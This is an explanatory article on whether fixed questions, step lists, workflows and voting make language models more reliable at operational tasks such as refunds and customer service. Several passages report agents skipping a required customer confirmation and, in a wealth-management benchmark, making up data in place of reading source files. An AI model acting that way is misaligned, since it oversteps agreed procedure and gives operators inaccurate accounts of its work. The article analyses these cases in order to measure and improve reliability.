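# Fixed task sequences, function calls and workflows for language models: do they make operational work more reliable?

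## What is fixed in advance and how reliability is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time in response to a prompt. Organisations use these models for operational work, the recurring tasks that keep a business or public service running, such as answering customers, processing claims and checking documents against rules. In free-form reasoning, the model chooses the content and order of its reasoning. In structured elicitation, a designer sets questions, steps or calls to other programs in advance, and the model works through them. Whether structure makes a model more reliable depends on which parts the designer fixed and on whether "reliable" means giving the right answer, following a procedure or behaving the same way every time.

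### One refund request, handled two ways

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a customer-service desk to test language models, with a second model playing the customer. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. Shop policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. She prefers whichever saves her more, and wants to hear both sums. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. The correct outcome is a single change to the shop's database, the return of the bottle.

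When the model reasons freely, it receives the whole policy, a list of functions it may use (find a user, fetch an order, issue a return) and the customer's message. At each turn it decides whether to ask a question, look something up or act, and it has to detect the conflict between the two requests itself.

A designer could instead write a program that follows the same steps in the same order for every refund. It gets the customer's email address, fetches the order, checks that the status is "delivered", gets the list of items coming back, computes the refund, waits for the customer to confirm and issues the return. The model only reads the replies and phrases the questions. The program can never pay out before the customer confirms, but it would serve this customer badly unless the designer had planned for someone who asks for a return and an exchange together and wants the two compared.

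That program fixes several things at once, and a designer could fix any of them alone:

- the questions, such as which order and which items
- the output format, such as an order number in a labelled field (constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format, can guarantee this)
- the programs that run, through function calls, which are structured requests from the model that make another program run with stated arguments
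- the order of the steps
- who decides the next step, the model or a program outside it

The last item probably matters most when a case turns up that nobody planned for.

### Reasoning, acting and choosing what comes next

Chain-of-thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, with no prescribed content. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) elicited it by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt lacked the worked reasoning, but wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 when the prompt included it. The benefit appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

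*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combines written reasoning in a loop with actions that reasoning alone cannot perform, such as fetching an order record. At each step the model receives an observation from its environment and chooses an action based on everything that has happened so far. It can choose from A ∪ L, where A is the set of actions that affect the environment and L is the set of all possible pieces of language. A choice from L, called a "thought", does not change the environment, but it becomes part of the record that the model reads at the next step. In the refund case, a thought might note that only one of the two requests can go ahead, the next action would fetch the order, and the observation would be the order's contents.

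ReAct's early results were mixed. On HotpotQA, whose questions need two or more Wikipedia passages, it answered 27.4% correctly, against 29.4% for chain-of-thought. On the fact-checking test FEVER, it scored 60.9% against 56.3%. Yao and colleagues also examined samples of failed HotpotQA runs. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's, but faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and only 16% of chain-of-thought's. In one frequent type of ReAct failure, the model repeated the same thoughts and actions. They attributed the faulty reasoning to ReAct's structure, which gave the model less flexibility in forming its reasoning steps. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed ReAct's performance on planning tasks to the close resemblance between the prompt's examples and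 the task, rather than to the interleaving of thought and action.

The loop outlasted the prompting method and became the usual mark of an agent, a model that uses tools, sees their results and chooses its own next action. The standard source for the distinction between workflows and agents is Anthropic's post *Building effective agents* (December 2024), which defines workflows as systems that run models and tools "through predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, where a system without a loop of planning, acting and observing is not an agent. Both kinds of system need a scaffold, the program and prompts around the model that determine when it runs and what information and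 tools it has.

*A Survey on Agent Workflow* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow as a graph whose nodes are steps and whose arrows show what may follow what. The simplest is a chain, where each model call works on the output of the one before and a program can check the result in between. Another common form sorts incoming messages, sending refund requests down one path and technical questions down another. The boundary with agents is blurry, since a single node of a workflow can itself contain an agent. Anthropic recommended workflows where a task is well defined and predictability matters, and agents where nobody can say in advance how many steps a problem will take, but warned that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. This advice comes from a model developer's work with customers, not from a controlled comparison.

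### Advisory and enforced constraints

The same rule, worded identically, can have quite different effects in a prompt and in a program. A constraint is advisory if it is text that the model is asked to follow, and enforced if a program outside the model imposes it.

The refund desk has some rules that are enforced in code and others that exist only as text. If the model tries to send money to a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the function returns an error and no money is sent. But the rule that the customer must first confirm a return exists only as text, so a model can issue the return without asking. The policy also requires the model to gather all the items for an exchange before calling the exchange function, because the function works only once. In one failed run, OpenAI's GPT-4o exchanged one item straight away, and the customer never got the second.

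Yao and colleagues measured the effect of the advisory text by deleting the policy from the prompt. On retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes seem to have come from common sense about how shops work. On airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and membership tiers are more arbitrary, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The benefit of advisory text also depends on how well the model can apply it. The weaker GPT-3.5's success rate on airline tasks barely changed (10.8% to 9.6%), apparently because it could not use the rules even when they were in the prompt.

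The order of steps can be advisory or enforced too. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) class most earlier ways of splitting up tasks as advisory, because the model controls the sequence. In their enforced version, a server withholds the next step until the model reports a result for the current one. This guarantees the order of the instructions, but not how well the model carries them out. Enforcement also needs something a program can check, which is easier for an order's status than for a customer's understanding of what she agreed to.

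### From prompts to trained reasoning

Researchers first fixed steps through prompts. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues had a model break a problem into easier subproblems and then solve them in order, with the earlier answers included in the prompt. In *Decomposed Prompting* (2022), Khot, Trivedi and colleagues gave each sub-task its own handler, which could be another prompt or ordinary software such as a search engine, and a controller program passed the results along. Both methods split a task into smaller steps, which is called task decomposition.

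Orchestration frameworks followed, which package these patterns so that developers do not have to write them from scratch. LangChain appeared in October 2022, Microsoft's AutoGen in 2023 and CrewAI in 2024. Yu and colleagues compare 24 such systems. In LangChain's version of the loop, the model names a tool and its arguments, and the framework runs the tool and returns the result to the model, until the model gives a final answer.

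Training then began to provide some of what prompts had provided. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model trained with rewards for correct final answers and for a simple layout that separated reasoning from answers, with no constraint on the reasoning itself. The company hypothesized that reasoning patterns defined by humans might limit what the model could discover. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model learned to check its own work and try alternative approaches. When DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language to make it readable, performance dropped slightly. The method depends on problems whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics and code. A model cannot use reasoning to recover a rule it has never seen, such as a shop's refund policy.

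A technique that beat an immediate answer in 2022 may add little to a newer model that already reasons at length unprompted. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that telling such models to think step by step brought only marginal gains and took 20–80% more time.

### Four measures, and why they come apart

Accuracy is the share of attempts that end in the right answer or outcome. Process adherence is how closely the system followed the prescribed steps, whatever the answer. Consistency is how much repeated runs resemble each other. Agreement with the operator's goal is whether the organisation running the system got what it wanted.

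The refund desk scores accuracy by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking that the customer heard the required information. This score does not measure adherence, so a model that skips the confirmation can still get full marks. Schabert and Peters combine accuracy and adherence as grounded accuracy, the share of all trials in which the answer is right and adherence meets a stated threshold. Neither accuracy nor adherence always matches the operator's goal, because an answer key may be wrong or a procedure badly written. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier checking had found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in them, and measured accuracy rose markedly without them.

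For consistency, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, which suits programming, where tests can pick out the attempt that works. If a task runs n times and succeeds c times, and C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a, the estimates for that task are:

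pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If a system succeeds in nine of ten runs, the chance that two of those runs picked at random both succeeded (pass^2) is 36/45, or 80%, while the chance that at least one did (pass@2) is 100%. A system with a true success rate of 90% on a task will succeed eight times in a row only about 43% of the time (0.9^8). A single run of eight steps also has a 43% chance of success if each step goes right 90% of the time, errors are independent, and none can be corrected.

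However, two systems with the same average success rate can have different pass^k. A system that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 43%, while one that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has a pass^8 of 90%. GPT-4o in 2024 succeeded on about 61% of retail attempts, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so its failures must have clustered heavily in particular tasks. A designer would want to know which ones, since making behaviour more repeatable doesn't help with a task that the model always gets wrong.

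Because pass^k falls whenever accuracy falls, some researchers measure consistency separately from accuracy. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the same kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the single-attempt success rate, so that 1 means full consistency. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate over repeated runs. The score is 0 at p = 0.5 and 0.64 at p = 0.9. It is also 1 at p = 0, so a system that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent.

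The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but overall reliability (an average of consistency, robustness to small changes and well-judged confidence) rose only a little. Repeated runs tended to contain similar kinds of action in different orders, whereas a fixed sequence sets the order in advance. Reliability improved more on τ-bench than on GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, though they note other possible causes.

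Reliability matters more when no one checks the system's work. A system that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to a clerk who reviews each refund. If it issues refunds unattended, each failure results in a wrong payment or an angry customer.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

To test whether a structure helps, an experiment should change the structure and keep the model, information, tools and computing budget the same. Many comparisons also change at least one of these.

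ReAct could consult Wikipedia and chain-of-thought could not, so the gap between them on FEVER partly reflects access to Wikipedia. Comparing ReAct with the same loop without the written thoughts is a closer test of written reasoning, and adding the thoughts raised scores by about two percentage points on each dataset.

Information is harder to equalise, because a structured prompt usually contains more of it. On SCAN, a test of turning commands into sequences of actions, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7% against 16.2% for chain-of-thought, but only the least-to-most prompts included examples of how to break commands down. When Zhou and colleagues gave the chain-of-thought baseline extra examples on another task, joining the last letters of twelve words, its score rose from 31.8% to 38.4%, still far below the 74.0% for least-to-most. On a similar letter task, Khot and colleagues wrote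 their whole procedure into a single chain-of-thought prompt. Separate handlers still did better, which is stronger evidence that the separation itself helped.

A larger computing budget, whether measured in tokens, model calls, money or waiting time, can raise a score without any new structure. In the ReAct experiments, sampling 21 chains of thought and taking the majority answer raised HotpotQA accuracy from 29.4% to 33.4%, compared with 27.4% for ReAct itself. But longer output alone is not enough. When Wei and colleagues had models print a row of dots in place of reasoning, the results were about the same as with no reasoning.

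Even careful designs leave some differences uncontrolled. Schabert and Peters gave the same models the same written procedures, either all at once or step by step. But the stepwise version cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much to run and included some extra instructions on handling results, and the researchers had used its logs to correct the procedures beforehand. The comparison therefore leaves open how well the all-at-once version would have done with the same money and attention.

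## Fixed questions and step lists inside one prompt

The simplest way to structure a model's work is to list in the prompt the questions it should answer or the steps it should take. The model works through them in order and then gives its conclusion, all in a single call. The list doesn't force the model to comply, but it changes what the model has written before it starts its answer.

### Attentive Reasoning Queries

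Parlant is an open-source framework for customer-service agents. Businesses write its guidelines as "when X, then Y". For each customer message, one model call decides which guidelines apply, another chooses functions to run and a third writes the reply. *Attentive Reasoning Queries* (Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz, 2025) describes the questions that Parlant puts in each call. The prompt contains a template in JSON, a text format of labelled fields. Each label is a question, and the model fills in the answer. The JSON format can itself reduce accuracy somewhat.

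The model first answers leading questions, which make it copy out the relevant instructions and facts and reach some intermediate judgements. It then writes its response. In an optional last step, it answers set questions about whether the response meets the requirements, and writes a new one if it does not.

Take a pizza shop with a guideline to check the stock whenever a customer asks for a drink. Suppose a customer asked for a cola, the agent checked, and the customer now wants a lemonade too. A model that answers straight away may treat the guideline as already dealt with. Parlant's questions, shortened here, would take it through the following:

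| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the condition, and does it apply now? | A customer asks for a drink. Yes, she has just asked for lemonade |
| What is the action? | Check whether the drink is in stock |
| Has the agent already done this? | Yes, fully, for the cola |
| Does the guideline now concern something new? | Yes, a different drink |
| Should the agent apply it again? | Yes |
| How strongly does it apply, from 1 to 10? | 9 |

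Parlant activates a guideline if the model gives it a score of at least 6. If the agent has followed the guideline before, the model must also have answered that it should apply again. The program does not act on the model's other judgements.

In the call that writes the reply, the model answers leading questions about what the customer needs and which of those needs the prompt has information about. Suppose the first draft confirms the lemonade and adds that the customer can collect the order herself. The verification questions require the model to list every fact and service in the draft with its source. The prompt never mentions collection, so the model has to revise the draft, which it may do up to five times.

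### A test on the developers' own scenarios

Karov and colleagues compared these questions with chain-of-thought and with direct answers, using GPT-4o and the same three calls throughout. They ran 87 scenarios from Parlant's own test suite five times each. In 22 scenarios the model only had to select the right guidelines. In the other 65 it had to handle the whole turn, and another model judged most of the replies against criteria written in advance.

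| Method | Selecting guidelines | Whole turn | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.4% | 85.3% | 81.5% |
| Chain-of-thought | 80.9% | 87.8% | 86.1% |
| Fixed questions | 84.2% | 92.2% | 90.2% |

Each method had 435 runs, so the 4.1-point lead over chain-of-thought is about 18 runs, or three to four scenarios. The lead over direct answers is about 38 runs, or seven to eight scenarios. In selecting guidelines, fixed questions beat chain-of-thought by about four runs out of 110, which is less than one scenario. Most of the improvement over direct answers there came from reasoning of any kind. On whole turns, the lead was about 14 runs out of 325, or slightly under three scenarios.

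The uncertainty is larger than it would be for 435 independent runs, because a scenario that is hard in one run is usually hard in the others. If each scenario had the same outcome in every run, a success rate of 88% on 87 scenarios would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, nearly as large as the lead over chain-of-thought. Using the same scenarios for every method should make the comparison somewhat more precise than that.

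Scenarios that passed with fixed questions and failed with chain-of-thought mostly involved deciding whether to follow a guideline again (the lemonade) or avoiding invented facts and services (the collection offer). Parlant's questions target these mistakes. But Karov and colleagues give no counts for either type, and they do not describe any scenarios that passed with chain-of-thought and failed with fixed questions.

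The comparison also gave the fixed questions some advantages. The developers had written them around known failures, and they call for tests on scenarios not used in development. The prompts for fixed questions included worked examples with the reasoning filled in, while the chain-of-thought prompts showed only the final output. Fixed questions also used more output tokens on average than chain-of-thought for writing replies (596 against 330) and choosing functions (550 against 180). They used fewer only for selecting guidelines (289 against 405). Guideline selection is therefore the best evidence that the choice of questions mattered and not just the amount of reasoning, but fixed questions led there by only four runs.

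### Does restating an instruction keep it in use?

Language models tend to make better use of information near the end of their context, the text they can currently read. Karov and colleagues argue that a model is therefore more likely to follow an instruction if it repeats it just before answering. As a model produces each token, it gives a weight to every earlier token, which is called attention. Karov and colleagues also suggest that copying a guideline strengthens the attention between it and the customer's message, but they did not test this.

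On this account, reasoning that strays from an instruction could make results worse. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Fails* that it often does. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with simple rules that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions that combine rules, some of which depend on others. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of 13 of the 14 models compared on IFEval and of every model on ComplexBench. The size of the drop varied widely. On IFEval, Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 90.6% to 90.2%.

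Li and colleagues also read more than 1,500 samples. Reasoning helped the model meet structural requirements, such as valid JSON, and unusual wording requirements. It hurt compliance when the model focused on content and failed to follow a simple rule, or added an explanation that broke one.

They then measured the attention on the rules while the model was writing its answer. If C is the set of prompt tokens that state the rules, and a_j(l, t) is the attention weight on token j in layer l of the model at step t, their measure is:

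constraint attention(l, t) = (1/|C|) × Σ a_j(l, t), summed over every j in C

This attention, averaged over the answer, was usually lower when the model had reasoned first. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it dropped more in cases where reasoning had made the answer worse. Part of the drop probably occurs because attention weights sum to 1 over everything the model can read, so a long stretch of reasoning leaves less for each token of the prompt. That alone would not explain the larger drop in cases where reasoning hurt, especially as the length of the reasoning had no meaningful correlation with success.

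These findings are consistent with the proposed mechanism but don't confirm it, because the measure counts only attention to a rule's original wording and would miss attention to a copy the model wrote just before its answer. The two sets of results also differ on free-form reasoning, which helped in Parlant's scenarios. The kind of rule may explain this difference, since deciding whether a guideline about drinks applies again takes some inference, while leaving out commas does not.

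Direct interventions are more informative. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes experiments that artificially increased the attention on an instruction to answer only in French. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was forced to keep writing to a set length, the added attention also made its output drift into discussing the instruction much more often.

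In *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, Lavrenko (2026) put a procedural instruction into the prompt twice. Across seven models and 300 medical multiple-choice questions, the share of responses that passed all eight checks on procedure rose from 90.2% to 93.2%, but the share of correct answers stayed at 60.2%.

The position of the restatement may matter too. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran Qwen3 models on IFEval with their built-in reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning lowered scores by 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. How relevant the reasoning was to a rule barely predicted whether the answer followed it, and the most relevant passage usually came in the first third of the reasoning. So mentioning a rule somewhere in the reasoning is not enough to ensure that the answer follows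 it. The study did not test whether moving the mention to the end would help.

Designers have less control over built-in reasoning than over the response. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that reasoning models followed instructions about their reasoning 15.6% of the time, compared with 57.3% for instructions about the response. A designer who wants particular questions answered should probably ask for the answers in the response.

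Li and colleagues tried four remedies, none of which restated the rules through fixed questions:

- Examples of corrected reasoning in the prompt had erratic effects, and cut Llama-3.1-70B's score on IFEval from 77.3% to 44.5%.
- Having the model review and revise its answer helped 11 of 14 models on IFEval but hurt 10 of 14 on ComplexBench.
- Letting the model decide whether to reason helped 10 of 14 models on IFEval, and all of them on ComplexBench.
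- Training a separate classifier to decide when the model should reason gave the most consistent gains.

Even the classifier often recovered only part of the performance lost to reasoning. It raised Llama-3-8B's IFEval score to 69.7%, still below the 75.2% the model had scored without reasoning.

Self-review has had mixed results, which is a reason for caution about Parlant's verification step, since Karov and colleagues did not test it separately. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that asking models to critique and refine their replies to complaints consistently made them handle the complaints less well, often by making a reasonable reply worse. Parlant's questions are narrower, such as whether a service appears in the prompt, and may be safer for that reason.

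### Detailed briefs also supply information

A step list can cover a single reply or a whole job. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) tested a GPT-4o-based agent on 12 tasks in a simulated office with a document store, a client database and a chat service. Each task had a high-autonomy brief, which focused on the outcome, and a low-autonomy brief, which also specified the sources, steps and output format. One task was to find discrepancies between the beneficiaries of a trust in the client database and those in the trust deed. Both briefs named the files, but the low-autonomy brief added five ordered steps, an instruction to use the local copies and a required upload at the end.

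With the detailed briefs, the agent passed 34 of 49 checkpoints instead of 24 and fully completed four tasks instead of two. It took slightly more actions per task (12.3 against 10.8) but cost slightly less ($0.124 against $0.137), apparently because it spent less effort on failed attempts to reach files.

The same files were in the agent's workspace under both briefs, but only the detailed brief told the agent to read them there. With the short brief, the agent often failed to get into the document store and sometimes made up data instead. On one task, adding up a client's assets, it passed 20% of checkpoints with the short brief, without opening the three source files, and 100% with the detailed one. Knowing where the files were could explain much of this difference, even if the order of the steps had no effect.

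More detail did not help on tasks that depended on messages, calendars and other tools. The agent passed about 35% of checkpoints with either brief because it still could not operate those tools reliably. Mistakes in calculating tax bands also persisted. There appears to have been only one attempt per brief, so the results for individual tasks are uncertain.

Written procedures have also helped models newer than GPT-4o. Ng and colleagues had models handle complaints from a simulated customer who revealed the details gradually. A judge model rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on how fairly the agent had treated the customer, including the process and the remedy. Adding a standard operating procedure to the prompt raised GPT-5's average from 3.45 to 3.92 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 3.50 to 3.90, with similar gains for two weaker models. Example cases alone helped less. Adding the cases to the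 procedure erased much of the gain, and GPT-5 fell back to 3.58. Ng and colleagues suspect that the models struggled to reconcile specific cases with general instructions. The procedure and the cases differed in content as well as form, so form alone may not explain the difference in their effects.

### Training a model to reason in a fixed form

A designer can also train a model to follow a fixed form without a prompt that prescribes it. Jansen (2026) did this in *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?* with questions-options-criteria, a 1991 framework for analysing design decisions. The model states the question, lists the options and criteria, weights each criterion and scores each option on every criterion. It then multiplies each score by the criterion's weight, adds the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total.

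Say a shop must choose between refunding and replacing a broken kettle. Speed has a weight of 3 and low cost a weight of 2. A refund scores 5 for speed and 1 for low cost, which makes 17. A replacement scores 2 for speed and 4 for low cost, which makes 14, so the model recommends the refund.

Jansen used the largest Qwen3.5 model, with 27 billion parameters, to generate training examples, then fine-tuned all five sizes on them. On 100 new questions, he checked the arithmetic and had another model choose between the answers of the fine-tuned and original versions.

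| Parameters | All calculations correct (of 100) | Preferred over untrained model of the same size (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 2 | 98 |
| 2 billion | 15 | 87 |
| 4 billion | 65 | 82 |
| 9 billion | 87 | 79 |
| 27 billion | 95 | 61 |

Larger models carried out the procedure much more reliably, but smaller ones improved most according to the judge. The judge preferred the smallest model's answers 98 times even though it almost never got the calculations right, so its answers cannot have improved because it weighed the options soundly. A likelier explanation is that the small models learned to write more like the 27-billion-parameter model that had produced their training examples. Jansen could have tested this by comparing them with models trained on free-form reasoning from the same source, but he compared them only with untrained models. He suggests simpler structures for small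 models, which seems sensible given their poor calculations, though he evaluated only one version of the training. *StyleBench* (2025), a comparison of reasoning styles across 15 open models, also found that smaller models guessed too early and followed instructions about their reasoning poorly.

Correct arithmetic shows that the model followed the procedure, but neither that nor a judge model's preference for the answer shows that the decision was right. If the kettle's owner needs a working one by tonight and no criterion covers that, the totals will be correct and still favour the refund.

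### Missing questions and questions that do not apply

Fixed questions can miss considerations the designer did not foresee, such as the refund customer's wish to compare a return with an exchange. Parlant allows for some of these by asking the model for up to three "insights" of its own. An insight that the customer is vegetarian can override a guideline to offer a meat dish, but it cannot override an explicit prohibition by the business.

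A model asked to supply the considerations may not find them all. In *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, Pehlke and Jansen (2025) ran a fixed analysis of a logistics problem 100 times, with models proposing the relevant factors. On average, the runs matched 55.5% of the 26 factors in an earlier study by people.

A question that does not apply can also cause errors. If the list includes a question about which delivered order the customer means, but her parcel never arrived, the model may pick an old order just to fill the field. Parlant makes some questions conditional. For example, the model classifies an action as one-off or continuous only if the agent has already performed it. But the model also determines whether the condition holds, and it can get that wrong.

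Other instructions in the prompt can also cancel the benefit of a good step list. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a step template that worked on its own did worse inside a longer production prompt that told the model to give its conclusion first. Steps that the model works through after stating its conclusion cannot inform that conclusion.

Step lists may hurt performance on unfamiliar problems. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which describes a system for solving abstract visual puzzles, reports informal trials during development of prompts that told the model to identify the objects, describe the transformation and then apply it. More prescriptive prompts led to worse results on the hardest puzzles and a narrower range of ideas. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) likewise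 argues that prescribed reasoning can conflict with the ways of reasoning that models have already learned in training. Anthropic's *Extended thinking tips* recommend starting with general instructions and adding specific steps only where the model goes wrong. Karov and colleagues similarly prefer to find their questions by experimenting and seeing where the model fails.

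## Splitting a task into separate model calls

When a model works through a list of steps in one call, everything it reads and writes stays in the same context. A designer can instead give each step its own call and have a program decide what text each call receives. At the refund desk, one call might read the customer's message and identify the order, a second might check that order against the returns policy, and a third might write the reply. The second call then has much less text to process, and a program can test its output before the next call runs. But if the customer wrote that the bottle arrived cracked and the first call left this out, later calls cannot take it into account. A call that receives only its own step also cannot plan for later steps, and if one call chooses which steps come next, a wrong choice affects every call after it.

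### How errors accumulate

If a task has s steps, each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and no error can be corrected, then:

P(whole task succeeds) = p^s

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. To finish 100 steps correctly nine times out of ten, a system needs to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

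The formula applies to one long call as much as to many short ones, so splitting a task does not remove the problem. Splitting can raise p by giving each call less to read, or lower it by leaving out something a call needs. It also lets a program check or repeat a single step. The formula underestimates the chance of success when later steps can catch earlier mistakes, or when failures cluster in a few hard cases.

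### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that pushes the error rate per step close to zero by sending the model the same prompt repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other.

To see how well this works, suppose that only two answers ever come up, the right one with probability p and a single wrong one with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every vote. The mirrored sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The original is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the same ratio holds for the total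 chances of winning:

P(right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power s gives the chance that every step of the task comes out right. For p = 0.99 and a million steps:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong result per step | Chance that all million steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
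| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring a lead of one more vote makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps in the task. The average number of votes per step is roughly k/(2p − 1), where k is the required lead and p is the probability that a single vote is correct. For k = 4, this is just over four votes.

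The formula requires p to be above 0.5 on every step. If the right answer has only a 40% chance on some step, it wins 23% of the time at k = 3 and less than 2% at k = 10, so more voting makes the system more consistent but less accurate. The votes must also be independent. Assuming a single wrong answer is cautious, because different wrong answers would split their votes.

The program also has to detect when two answers are the same. MAKER required exact matches, which suits a move in a game or an account code better than a letter to a customer. The need for matching answers is also a reason to give each call very few steps. If each step is 99% accurate, a call that carried out 1,000 steps would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, completing a million-step task with such calls would cost about 17,000 times as much as using one call per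 step.

The test of MAKER used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini made one move. The prompt contained the rules, the positions of the disks, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next one. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The model returned its move and the new positions, which went into the next prompt.

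With k = 3, the system made every move correctly. In earlier work that the paper cites, reasoning models that had to write out the entire solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

Each step needed a lead of three votes, and so at least three calls, which brought the run to more than 3.1 million calls. Meyerson and colleagues therefore chose the model by its projected cost for the whole task. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors per step and gpt-4.1-nano was the cheapest per token, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest projected cost among the commercial models, by thousands of dollars. Its error rate on short responses was around 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of a perfect run is 99.9% according to the formula.

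The puzzle suits this method unusually well because its steps are all alike, the designers put a known correct procedure in every prompt, and three short lists of disks contain all the information later steps need. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program could also solve it. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out a known plan (execution) separately from whether it can find the plan (insight).

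In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the model also proposed ways to divide the problem, and the proposals were put to a vote. With enough votes, the system solved every product of two five-digit numbers and 95% of products of two six-digit numbers. A disputed insurance claim is harder to divide because it may need a step that nobody listed, and voting on the listed steps won't supply it.

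### When votes fail together

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full run of a million steps, a few were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 votes to settle. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the wrong responses they reproduce, the model read the list for one peg from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. These responses chose the same move but recorded the new positions differently, so their votes counted toward different answers.

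MAKER reduced such repeated errors by discarding any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The error rate jumped to around 10% for responses longer than about 700 tokens, apparently because the model was repeating its reasoning. When Meyerson and colleagues repaired badly formatted responses and allowed long ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent.

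Even slight dependence between votes limits how far voting can reduce the error rate. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, consider a simple case in which, with probability ρ, all the votes on a step are copies of one draw. If a single draw is wrong with probability ε, the error rate after voting cannot fall below ρ × ε. With ε at 1 in 1,000 and ρ at 1%, at least ten steps in a million would go wrong on average, however many votes the system collected.

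Different models can still make the same errors. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models vote on how to settle prediction markets. Each model was right about 82% of the time, so a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time if their errors had been independent. The correlations between their errors were 0.53 to 0.69, and voting improved accuracy by about one percentage point. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) derives conditions under which a network of unreliable calls resolves a task, but it assumes that each call returns either a correct result or nothing usable, so it is of limited help when models agree on a wrong answer.

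### More faithful reasoning, less accurate answers

An organisation that audits decisions may also want the written steps to show the real reasons for the outcome. Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model can follow every prescribed step and answer correctly even if the text of those steps has little influence on the answer.

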